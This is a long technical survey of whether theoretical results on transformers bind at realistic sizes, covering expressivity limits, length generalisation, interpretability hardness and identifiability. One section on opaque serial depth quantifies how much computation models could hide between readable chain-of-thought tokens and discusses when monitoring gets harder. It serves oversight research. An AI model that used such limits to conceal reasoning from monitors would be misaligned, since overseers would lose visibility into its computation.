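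Bounds for language models can also rank them in the wrong order. The token-level bound is 4.28 bits for LLaMA2-7B, 4.51 for the 13B model and 6.39 for the 70B model, although larger models in the LLaMA family generally fit the data better. With 1.2 trillion tokens and two bits per weight, the square root in the compression formula is about 0.06 for the smallest model and 0.20 for the largest. If the loss can range over 20 bits, this term adds 1.3 bits to the smallest model's bound and 4 bits to the largest's, a difference that outweighs the larger model's better fit. Finzi and colleagues get bounds that tighten as models grow, because they increase the data in proportion to the parameters.

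## Do impossibility and hardness theorems bind at real sizes?

Generalisation bounds limit how badly a trained network can do. Impossibility and hardness theorems show instead that some tasks are impossible for every transformer once the input is long enough, or that some questions about a network take too long to answer once the network is large enough. Whether such a theorem matters for a particular model depends on the input length or network size at which it takes effect.

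### Parity and diluted attention

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens. In each layer, several attention heads move information between positions. A head gives every position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors at those positions.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, asked whether attention heads of this kind can compute parity, or decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Changing any one symbol changes the answer, but Hahn proved that in a string of n symbols it moves a transformer's final output by only O(1/n). The transformer's predictions for the two strings therefore become nearly identical as n grows.

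The hidden constant depends on the weights and can be very large. If a head's scores lie between −A and A, one position can receive at most 1/(1 + (n − 1)·e^(−2A)) of the attention. This limit falls to one half at about 22,000 tokens when A = 5, and at about 485 million when A = 10. A head with a moderately large range of scores can therefore concentrate its attention on one position in any input that current models accept.

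Hahn's other theorem concerns hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can make the heads attend to those symbols, so that the output depends on at most c of the others, however long the input is. The proof removes one layer at a time, each time replacing c with c·(2^c·kH + 1), where H is the number of heads and k is a constant that has to be large. Even if H and k were both 1, c would grow from 1 to 3, then 27, then 3.6 billion. For a three-layer transformer, the proof therefore rules out parity only on strings of more than 3.6 billion symbols.

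Hahn pointed out that the results are asymptotic and that, for any maximum length, one could build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a small transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. It has two layers, two heads per layer and nine dimensions.

1. A head in the first layer averages over the whole string, which gives k/n, where k is now the number of 1s.
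2. A small ReLU network at each position i compares i with k and marks only position k.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd.

The construction answered correctly on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols. It also confirms Hahn's result about soft attention, because its confidence approaches zero as strings get longer. For strings of even length n, the final score is at most 2/n² in size. At n = 1,000, the model gives the right answer a probability of at most 50.00005%, which 16-bit arithmetic would round to exactly one half. Chiang and Cholak showed that layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a fixed variance, can restore full confidence. This works only without the small constant that practical implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

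Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads as this solution, using many settings, but none learned parity. In their construction, a tiny change to a single weight is enough to ruin the answer, so the solution is very hard to reach by gradient descent. These transformers therefore failed at lengths where no theorem rules out computing parity.

Hahn's lemma still helped to explain a practical problem. Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers to report the first symbol of a string. After training on strings of length 10, the models did barely better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. In a simplified version of the model, the first position's attention score has to exceed the others by more than the natural logarithm of the length, which is 2.3 for 10 symbols and 6.9 for 1,000. Multiplying all the scores by that logarithm fixed the problem. It also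 raised a translation system's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4 when the system was trained on short sentences and tested on long ones.

### Why a circuit class forbids nothing at one length

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, computing with numbers of about log n bits on inputs of length n, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if a simple program can generate a circuit that solves it for each input length n, with depth that stays constant and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially as n increases. The gates can include threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on.

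Parity is in TC⁰, but graph connectivity is not if standard but unproven conjectures hold. Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network, which resembles following a long chain of inferences.

Membership in TC⁰ depends entirely on what happens as n grows. Suppose we change the connectivity problem so that the answer is "no" for every input that isn't exactly 100 bits long. The new problem is in TC⁰, because a lookup table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries handles that length, and 2¹⁰⁰ is a constant. The table is far too big to build, but the definition of TC⁰ doesn't exclude it. Proving that a particular transformer fails at 100 bits requires a bound in terms of its actual number of layers, neurons or bits.

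Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, derive similar limits from the small amount of memory needed to simulate a transformer. They call such complexity results "mere warnings" because the results depend on unproven conjectures and apply only above an unknown size.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without assuming any conjecture, that a transformer with L layers needs a width of n^Ω(1) to apply L functions one after another to an input of n tokens. However, the Ω(1) in the exponent could be any positive constant. If it were 0.1, with no other constant, the bound for an input of a million tokens would be a width of only about 4.

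### How many layers for how many tokens?

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated what input lengths a given number of layers can handle for two problems. One is recognising a regular language, which means checking a string with a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and reads one symbol at a time. They proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for strings of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up.

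By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 tokens and 80 layers can handle 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 instead, apparently because it omits the rounding.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested what training achieves on a hard regular language. Each token is a rearrangement of five objects, and the model has to track the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They trained transformers of width 512 on 100 million sequences and, for each depth, recorded the furthest position n at which the best model was at least 95% accurate. The results fit d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers.

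| Layers | Length guaranteed by the construction | Length reached in training (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 24 | 16 | 313 |

The construction needs 4 more layers each time the string length doubles, while the trained networks need 4.8. But the trained networks handled much longer strings at every depth tested. If both formulas continued to hold at greater depths, the construction would match the trained networks only at 109 layers and 67 million tokens.

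The experiment also supports the theory's main prediction, that extra width is a poor substitute for depth. At six layers, the reachable length grew only logarithmically with width, and increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 added only about 22 tokens. The fitted formula implies that a six-layer network would need a width of about 700 trillion to match the 24-layer network's 313 tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond the widths tested.

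For graph connectivity on n points, 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers are enough. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion points, which they call practically unbounded. But their construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about 10²⁸ for a graph of that size. A context of a million tokens has room for a graph of only 99 points, for which 32 layers are enough, so context length limits this construction long before depth does.

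### A bound with every constant stated

Peng and colleagues proved a limit that applies to actual layers. The task is function composition. A prompt lists the values of two functions, such as each person's mother and each person's profession, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. Each function has n possible inputs and n possible outputs. Let H be the number of attention heads, d the number of values that each head outputs, and p the number of bits per value. The theorem states that if

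H(d + 1)p < n·log₂ n,

then a single attention layer can't answer every such question correctly. If the right-hand side exceeds the left by R, the layer's error rate over random functions and questions is at least R/(3n·log₂ n).

The proof works by counting bits. The layer's answer depends on a weighted average, and the part of the prompt that lists the professions contributes d sums and one total weight per head, or H(d + 1)p bits across H heads at p bits per number. A complete list of the professions takes n·log₂ n bits. If H(d + 1)p is less than n·log₂ n, two different lists produce the same contribution, and the layer must give a wrong answer for at least one of them. The head can't pick out only the relevant profession, because the identity of John's mother isn't yet available when the head computes its attention weights.

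The next table applies the inequality to single layers of three models, assuming 16-bit values. The second model is a test architecture from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), with heads of the usual size for its width.

| Layer | Heads × values per head | H(d + 1)p | Smallest n at which the bound applies | Input length in tokens |
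|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 64 | 12,480 | 1,218 | 1,024 |
| DeepMind test model | 16 × 128 | 33,024 | 2,875 | 512 |
| GPT-3 | 96 × 128 | 198,144 | 14,350 | 2,048 |

The prompt has to state 2n facts, so none of these models could read a prompt long enough for the theorem to apply, even at one token per fact. (The theorem's statement calls d the embedding dimension, but the proof uses the size of a head's output. Using the full width of 2,048 for the test model would raise its threshold to about 34,800.)

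Just above the threshold, the minimum error rate that the theorem guarantees is close to zero. For the test model, this minimum reaches 18% at twice the threshold, and it can never exceed a third. A modern context window of a million tokens could hold such a prompt, but the theorem covers only one-layer models, and today's models have dozens of layers. A two-layer model can identify John's mother in the first layer and retrieve her profession in the second.

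Peng and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that the language models of early 2024 often failed at composition with far smaller domains than the theorem requires. Those models had many layers, which the theorem doesn't cover, so it doesn't explain their failures or predict the size at which models fail.

Their theorem about chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, takes effect only at an even larger n. It states that one layer needs Ω(√(n/(Hdp))) written steps to apply a function many times in a row. The proof uses a constant of 1/100, so for the test model's layer the bound reaches a single step only when n is about 328 million.

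Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, used a similar argument for induction heads, which interpretability researchers have found in many language models. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that came after it. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with h heads, dimension m and p bits of precision can do this for n tokens only if hmp = Ω(n). A two-layer transformer can do it with a constant number of heads, constant dimension and about log n bits of precision.

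The rounding in their appendix takes about 4p bits per number, which gives the bound a constant. With that constant, the bound would begin to apply to the test model's layer at roughly 264,000 tokens. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on this task while two-layer ones learned it. The theorem is right about which architecture does better, but the one-layer models' difficulties probably begin at inputs much shorter than the bound covers.

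### Learning from short inputs

Length generalisation means doing well on inputs longer than any seen in training. The most successful theory of it uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting symbols. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, the theory predicts that a transformer trained on short examples will also handle long ones. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the theory's guarantee assumes an idealised learner and describes what happens as training lengths increase without limit.

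Experiments support the prediction. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages that C-RASP can express and fell steadily with length for the others.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that the required length of training strings can be computed for one-layer C-RASP programs and, with some restrictions, for two-layer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that it can't be computed for C-RASP in general. If it could, anyone could decide whether two programs always agree by testing them on every string up to that length, and no algorithm can decide that for all C-RASP programs. Each task still has some sufficient training length, but no formula based on the size of the program can give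 it.

The same paper does give a bound on training length for fixed-precision transformers, and it grows exponentially with program size. The bound is tight, so some tasks need training strings that long. If the length grew as 2^s with program size s, a program of size 40 could need strings of about a trillion symbols. The experiments with 200 symbols worked, so their tasks were evidently much easier than the worst case.

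*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes a paradox that follows from having no computable bound. C-RASP can express parity with any cap k, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise on it. But if k is a million and the test strings have 500 symbols, the capped task is identical to ordinary parity, which transformers fail to learn, so the prediction can hold only at lengths that nobody tests.

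### Counting the steps a model can hide

Limits on depth matter for safety because developers monitor models by reading their chains of thought. A transformer can do only a limited amount of sequential work before it has to output a token, so a long enough calculation must pass through text that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantify this limit by defining a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point and the next.

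An operation on one or two numbers counts as one step. Adding up n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, because separate pairs can be added at the same time. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons and one output, the two hidden layers and the output take 2, 4 and 3 steps, for a total depth of 9. The same method gives upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths.

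| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

Input length has little effect on depth, and doubling it adds only 20 steps for the largest model. DeepMind's automatic calculator gives figures about 28% higher than these, because it misses some ways to shorten the chain.

An upper bound on the model's hidden sequential work helps a safety argument because the model can't exceed it. But the argument also needs a lower bound on the sequential work the task requires, which is much harder to get. Adding a million numbers takes only 20 sequential steps, so 11,662 steps allow a great deal of hidden computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning problems that shallow circuits can't solve under widely believed conjectures, but those results again describe how the required depth grows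 with problem size. They don't show that any particular harmful plan takes more than 11,662 steps.

The original definition also contains an asymptotic condition. It considers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters, in order to exclude giant lookup tables. For a single network, that condition has no definite meaning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replaced it with a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and input length S, the depth is then roughly

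L·(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 2,624. Sheffield and colleagues found no value above 17,000 for any open model with a written chain of thought. A model that passed its internal activations instead of text from one reasoning step to the next would multiply its depth by the number of steps, so a thousand steps would raise 2,624 to 2.6 million.

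The upper bound on depth depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines many tokens at once over a series of rounds. Its depth is at most 23,571 if the information passed between rounds is interpretable, and at most 608,016 if it isn't. The same automatic method gives an upper bound of 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B.

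Depth is also only a proxy for how easily people can monitor a model. OpenAI's chief scientist said GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

### Is finding a circuit hard?

Hardness theorems can also apply to the study of networks. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, analyses circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites it among several works on the difficulty of explaining models.

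A simple example shows how such a search can be hard. Suppose a network raises an alarm whenever at least one of its hidden neurons fires. Each neuron fires on some of 1,000 test inputs, and every input makes at least one neuron fire. The smallest circuit that preserves every alarm is the smallest set of neurons in which at least one fires on each input. Finding this set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. A method that solved every instance in polynomial time would let us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

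NP-hardness concerns the worst instances as their size grows, so it leaves three ways out at real sizes.

The circuit may be small enough to find by exhaustive search. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. There are about 480 million ways to choose five of them, which a computer could search if each test were quick, but there are about 10²⁴ ways to choose 20, which is too many to search.

An approximate answer may be good enough. In the alarm example, a greedy method repeatedly picks the neuron that covers the most remaining inputs. For 1,000 inputs, its circuit is at most 7.5 times as large as the smallest one, and often much closer to it in size.

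The instance may also have structure that makes it easier to solve. If only one neuron fires on a particular input, that neuron must be in the circuit, and enough of these forced choices can complete the search. Peng and colleagues note that programs now solve very large practical instances of 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, though only after decades of work on methods that exploit their structure.

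Practical circuit-discovery methods already run in polynomial time. The computation needed by CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. This would contradict NP-hardness only if the method always found the smallest faithful circuit. Proving that a circuit matches the network on every possible input would take further computation.

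Hardness proofs rely on networks designed to encode a difficult puzzle, and there is no reason to expect training to produce them. But when many neurons share each feature, as in some small networks trained to compute in superposition, few choices are forced, so the search could be harder than in the alarm example. To find out which case is more typical, researchers would have to take trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and compare the circuits that fast methods find with the smallest ones.

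## Do theorems about unique features survive small errors?

People who look for the features or circuits inside a network assume that there is one right answer. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the data or the network's behaviour determines its internal features uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them. Most of these theorems assume that networks match each other, or their data, exactly, but trained networks do so only approximately.

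### Equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

Many language models and classifiers turn an input x into a vector f(x) with M coordinates, store a vector g(y) for every possible output y, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem about such models. If two of them give exactly the same probabilities on every input, then f(x) = A·f′(x), where f and f′ are the two models' representations and A is a fixed invertible matrix.

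The proof needs only linear algebra. The log of the ratio of y's probability to that of a reference output y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). M outputs whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent give M equations, which determine f(x). GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions, so it has enough outputs.

Nielsen and colleagues asked what happens if two models' probabilities are only nearly equal, as measured by the KL divergence. The KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so unlikely outputs barely affect it, but the proof relies on them as much as on likely ones. Suppose one model is almost certain that an image shows a cat, and gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁶ and "truck" 10⁻¹². If a second model swaps those two probabilities, the KL divergence is only 0.000014 nats, but the log ratio of dog to truck changes by 27.6.

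Their counterexample works the same way. Each input's representation lies near the vector for its correct output, and all the output vectors have length ρ. A second model shuffles the output vectors among the outputs and moves the input representations to match. Both models still give the correct outputs the highest probability, but for some shuffles no linear map connects their representations. Increasing ρ raises that probability in both models, so the KL divergence between them shrinks even though their representations don't change.

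| Length ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A canonical correlation of 1 would mean that a linear map connects the representations perfectly. Here it stays near zero, so two models can come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated representations.

A stricter distance between models restores a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues' log-likelihood variance distance rescales the logarithms of the models' probabilities by how much they vary, then takes the largest discrepancy between them. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the rescaled representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the representation's width. The bound has no hidden constant, but it is uninformative unless ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.00012 for a width of 4,096.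 Because the distance is a maximum, a single rare token on which the models differ could push it above that threshold.

In one experiment, two training runs of a CIFAR-10 image classifier with a two-dimensional final representation reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The distance between the models was about 1.55, for which the theorem gives a useless bound of 6.2. Their KL divergence was also large, at about 1.1 nats. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can represent the same data differently, but it doesn't test models whose outputs nearly agree.

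Wider networks learned more similar representations than the bound guarantees. On an artificial task with widths from 16 to 256 and 20 random starts per width, both the distance between models and the dissimilarity of their representations fell as width grew. The two quantities moved together even where the bound was vacuous.

### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

Even the exact theorem determines only the representation as a whole, not which of its directions are meaningful features, because the matrix A can mix all the coordinates. Sparsity could identify those directions, since features that are seldom active leave a pattern in the data that an arbitrary mixture would destroy.

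Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for that pattern. An encoder turns a layer's activations into a longer vector z whose entries are mostly zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as Dz, where each column of the matrix D is a candidate feature direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of z. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

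In 2006, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved that such directions can be unique. Their theorem assumes that every data point is an exact combination of k of the m directions, that any 2k directions are linearly independent, and that the data include at least k + 1 suitably varied examples of every set of k active features. Under these conditions, any other dictionary of m directions that represents the data equally sparsely is the same dictionary, reordered and rescaled. For 100 features with three active, the theorem requires 646,800 examples. For 10,240 features with 32 active, the settings of the SAE that Vompa trained on Qwen3-4B, it requires about 10⁹⁴. Fewer examples may be enough for uniqueness, but no dataset will ever contain every combination of 32 features.

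A more basic problem is that reconstruction alone can't separate two features that always appear together, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The sparsity penalty can even favour wrongly merging them. For two perpendicular features that are always active together at strength 1, the penalty is 2 if the SAE represents them separately, but only 1.41 if it merges them into one direction. The choice of k matters too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites *Sparse but Wrong*, which found that an incorrect sparsity setting leads to incorrect features.

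The theorem also describes a perfect solution, which training may not find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. An algorithm paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

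Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Chance can't explain the matches, because a cosine of 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero for random directions at Pythia's width of 768. SAEs therefore find real structure, but each run finds a different part of it. Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

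Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who found no feature for some concept in one SAE could therefore have found one by training with another seed.

Longer training raised the overlap, but larger dictionaries and more active features lowered it. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap for smaller SAEs of that kind on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training problem's many local optima, and recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up activations instead of a complete list of what the model uses.

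Later work has tried to make the features more stable. For example, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed SAEs whose directions must be weighted averages of real activations. But equal performance doesn't show that two SAEs learned the same features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues. They can reconstruct activations equally well with different dictionaries, just as Nielsen and colleagues' classifiers reached the same loss with different representations.

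### From endless chains to explicit errors

Other researchers study which concepts all good models of the world would share. In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the telephone theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. According to the theorem, when information passes through an endless chain of steps, each depending only on the one before, nothing about the start survives in the limit except what the steps eventually pass on perfectly.

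In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the theorem gives no result for chains of finite length. Finite chains can differ greatly from the limit. If each step copies one bit and flips it with probability 0.1%, no information about the original bit survives in the limit, but 0.56 bits remain after 100 steps and 0.013 bits after 1,000. With an error rate of one in a million, it takes 100,000 steps to fall to 0.56 bits.

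*Natural Latents* (2025) replaces the endless chain with two conditions on a variable Λ that summarises what two observations, X₁ and X₂, have in common:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone gives as much information about Λ as both observations together, and so does X₂ alone.

The bias of a die is a natural latent for two batches of 1,000 rolls of that die. Each batch reveals the bias fairly accurately, and the bias accounts for everything the batches have in common. These two conditions hold exactly only in special cases, so the theory gives each one an error, ε, measured as a KL divergence. If two people agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and each uses a natural latent, their latents carry nearly the same information, and the theory gives an explicit bound on the difference.

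This result fails if the two people's probabilities differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers a channel that carries a million bits. One person is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Their distributions are about 50 bits apart in KL divergence, which is small only in comparison with a million. Yet one has a natural latent containing a million bits and the other has an empty one, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. One commenter replied that this may be reasonable, because a short scientific paper can also change how its readers divide up the world.

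### A lemma that rare events overturned

A natural latent can be partly random, which makes it awkward to use. Wentworth and David Lorell wanted to prove that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, so does one that is nearly a fixed function of either observation. Their proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, depended on a lemma they published in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025).

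The lemma concerns a latent Λ whose two redundancy errors are each at most ε. Suppose we replace Λ with Λ′, a fresh random draw based on X₂ alone. Once X₂ is known, X₁ adds no information about Λ′, so the redundancy error for X₂ is zero. The lemma's stated bound on the redundancy error for X₁ was 9ε.

The proof first mixed Λ with a constant to make every error tiny. It then replaced the KL divergence with a squared distance, which is accurate when the two distributions are nearly equal. Three steps of length √(ε/2) gave the factor of 9. But the mixing shrinks both distributions' probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't get any closer to 1. The approximation can therefore fail no matter how small the errors become.

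Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake after about 20 hours of working through the proof. In the discussion of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, they posted an example in which the error grew by a factor of more than ten. With Lorell's help, they extended it to a family of examples in which that factor has no upper limit. Wentworth and Lorell's own numerical search had suggested that a bound of 8ε was enough, except for some similar examples that they had taken for rounding errors.

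The smallest counterexamples use only three variables, each 0 or 1. Setting the least important probabilities in the posted family to zero leaves a version that is easy to check by hand:

- Half the time, X₁ and X₂ are both 0 and Λ is a fair coin toss.
- Otherwise X₁ is 1 and Λ is 0. X₂ is then also 1, except in a rare case with overall probability μ, when it is 0.

X₁ gives all the available information about Λ, so its error is zero. Predictions from X₂ are wrong only in the rare case, where they give Λ 50/50 odds although it is certainly 0. The error in that case is ln 2 nats, so ε is about 0.69μ. After resampling, Λ′ can be 1 in the rare case. Given only that X₁ = 1, the probability that Λ′ = 1 is about μ, so the error is about ln(1/μ) nats when this happens. The new error is about μ·(½ ln(1/μ) − 0.19).

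| Probability μ of the rare case | New error divided by ε |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.0 |
| 1 in a million | 9.7 |
| 1 in a trillion | 19.7 |

The lemma assumes that no probability is zero, but replacing the zeros with small enough positive numbers barely changes these ratios. So no constant works for every distribution, although the ratio grows slowly here and reaches 100 only when μ is about 10⁻⁶⁰.

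The posted family also has a misleading limit. As its setting c shrinks to zero, the new error divided by the sum of the old ones approaches 5(r + 1)/11, where r is the family's other setting. For r = 20 million, the limit is about 9.1 million, but at the value of c posted with it, 10⁻⁹¹, the directly calculated ratio is only about 137.

Lorell repaired the lemma in October 2025 by switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the measure of error. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, so a rare event can't make an unlimited contribution. With this measure, the errors after resampling are at most five times the sum of the original errors, including the mediation error.

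The main theorem took longer to prove. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood searched numerically for the worst case and found a ratio of 1.82 for binary variables, but they did not prove the theorem. In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a proof in the proof checker Lean. The proof keeps the KL divergence and shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the original's. Others soon reduced the constant to 96, and a lower bound shows that it cannot go below 1.948.

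The size of the constant determines when the theorem is useful. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* points out that two trivial latents are always available, one that never changes and one that copies an observation. For two binary observations, the better of these has an error of at most half a bit. With a constant of 1,771, the theorem's bound improves on that only when the original errors total less than 0.0003 bits. The threshold rises to 0.005 bits with a constant of 96, and would be 0.25 bits with a constant of 2.

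### Do representations converge as models grow?

Weak uniqueness theorems would matter less if networks converged on the same representation as they grew. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that they do. Its most striking evidence is that as language models get larger, their representations of captions look more like vision models' representations of the matching images.

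Part of this trend comes from how researchers measured similarity. To compute a popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), they measure how similar a model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare these similarities between two models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that even unrelated representations get a positive score, of order d/n for width d and n inputs. For independent Gaussian activations of equal width, the expected score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, the number in the original study, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at 4,096. Reducing the second score to 0.01 would take about 400,000 inputs. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which reduces the bias, but it still grows with width.

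Depth adds to the bias because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 chances for a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected both biases by shuffling which caption goes with which image and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. They counted as similarity only the part of a score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each score followed the language models' ability.

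| Similarity score | Correlation with ability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last score measures how much two models agree on the ten inputs most similar to each input. Chance agreement is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

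Agreement on nearest neighbours differs from the linear equivalence that the identifiability theorem guarantees. A linear map can stretch one direction a hundredfold and change every input's nearest neighbours, so two models with identical outputs could score poorly on this measure. Two models can also agree on neighbours without any linear map between their representations.

The evidence on neighbours also depends on the number of inputs. The ten nearest of 1,024 images are the closest 1%, but choosing the ten nearest of a million means picking out the closest 0.001%, which requires much finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement between vision and language models drops as the dataset grows. The models agree well on broad categories but less on the order of items within a category. It also found that agreement stopped rising with ability in recent language models.

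*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the upward trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Vision and language models still agree far less with each other than two models of the same kind do. Captions matter because each one describes only part of a scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that this consistency changes with model size. A rising score could therefore mean that larger models are less affected by wording, even if their underlying representation of the scene is no closer to a vision model's.

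## What can be established about one particular network?

A trained network is a finite list of numbers, so we can analyze it directly by computer instead of relying on a theorem about networks in general. Several methods use a network's weights to calculate a figure for that particular network. They differ in how much computation they need, which inputs the figure covers, and whether they give a proof, an estimate or a statistical bound.

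The simplest method is to run the network on every possible input. This works for a network that reads four integers between 0 and 63, because it has only 16.8 million possible inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a checker that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try them all. When there are too many inputs to try, a proof has to use the network's weights.

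### Pushing a whole region through the network

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. Layer by layer, the verifier calculates a set that is certain to contain all the activations the region can produce. If every point in the final set gives the right label, the network labels every image in the region correctly.

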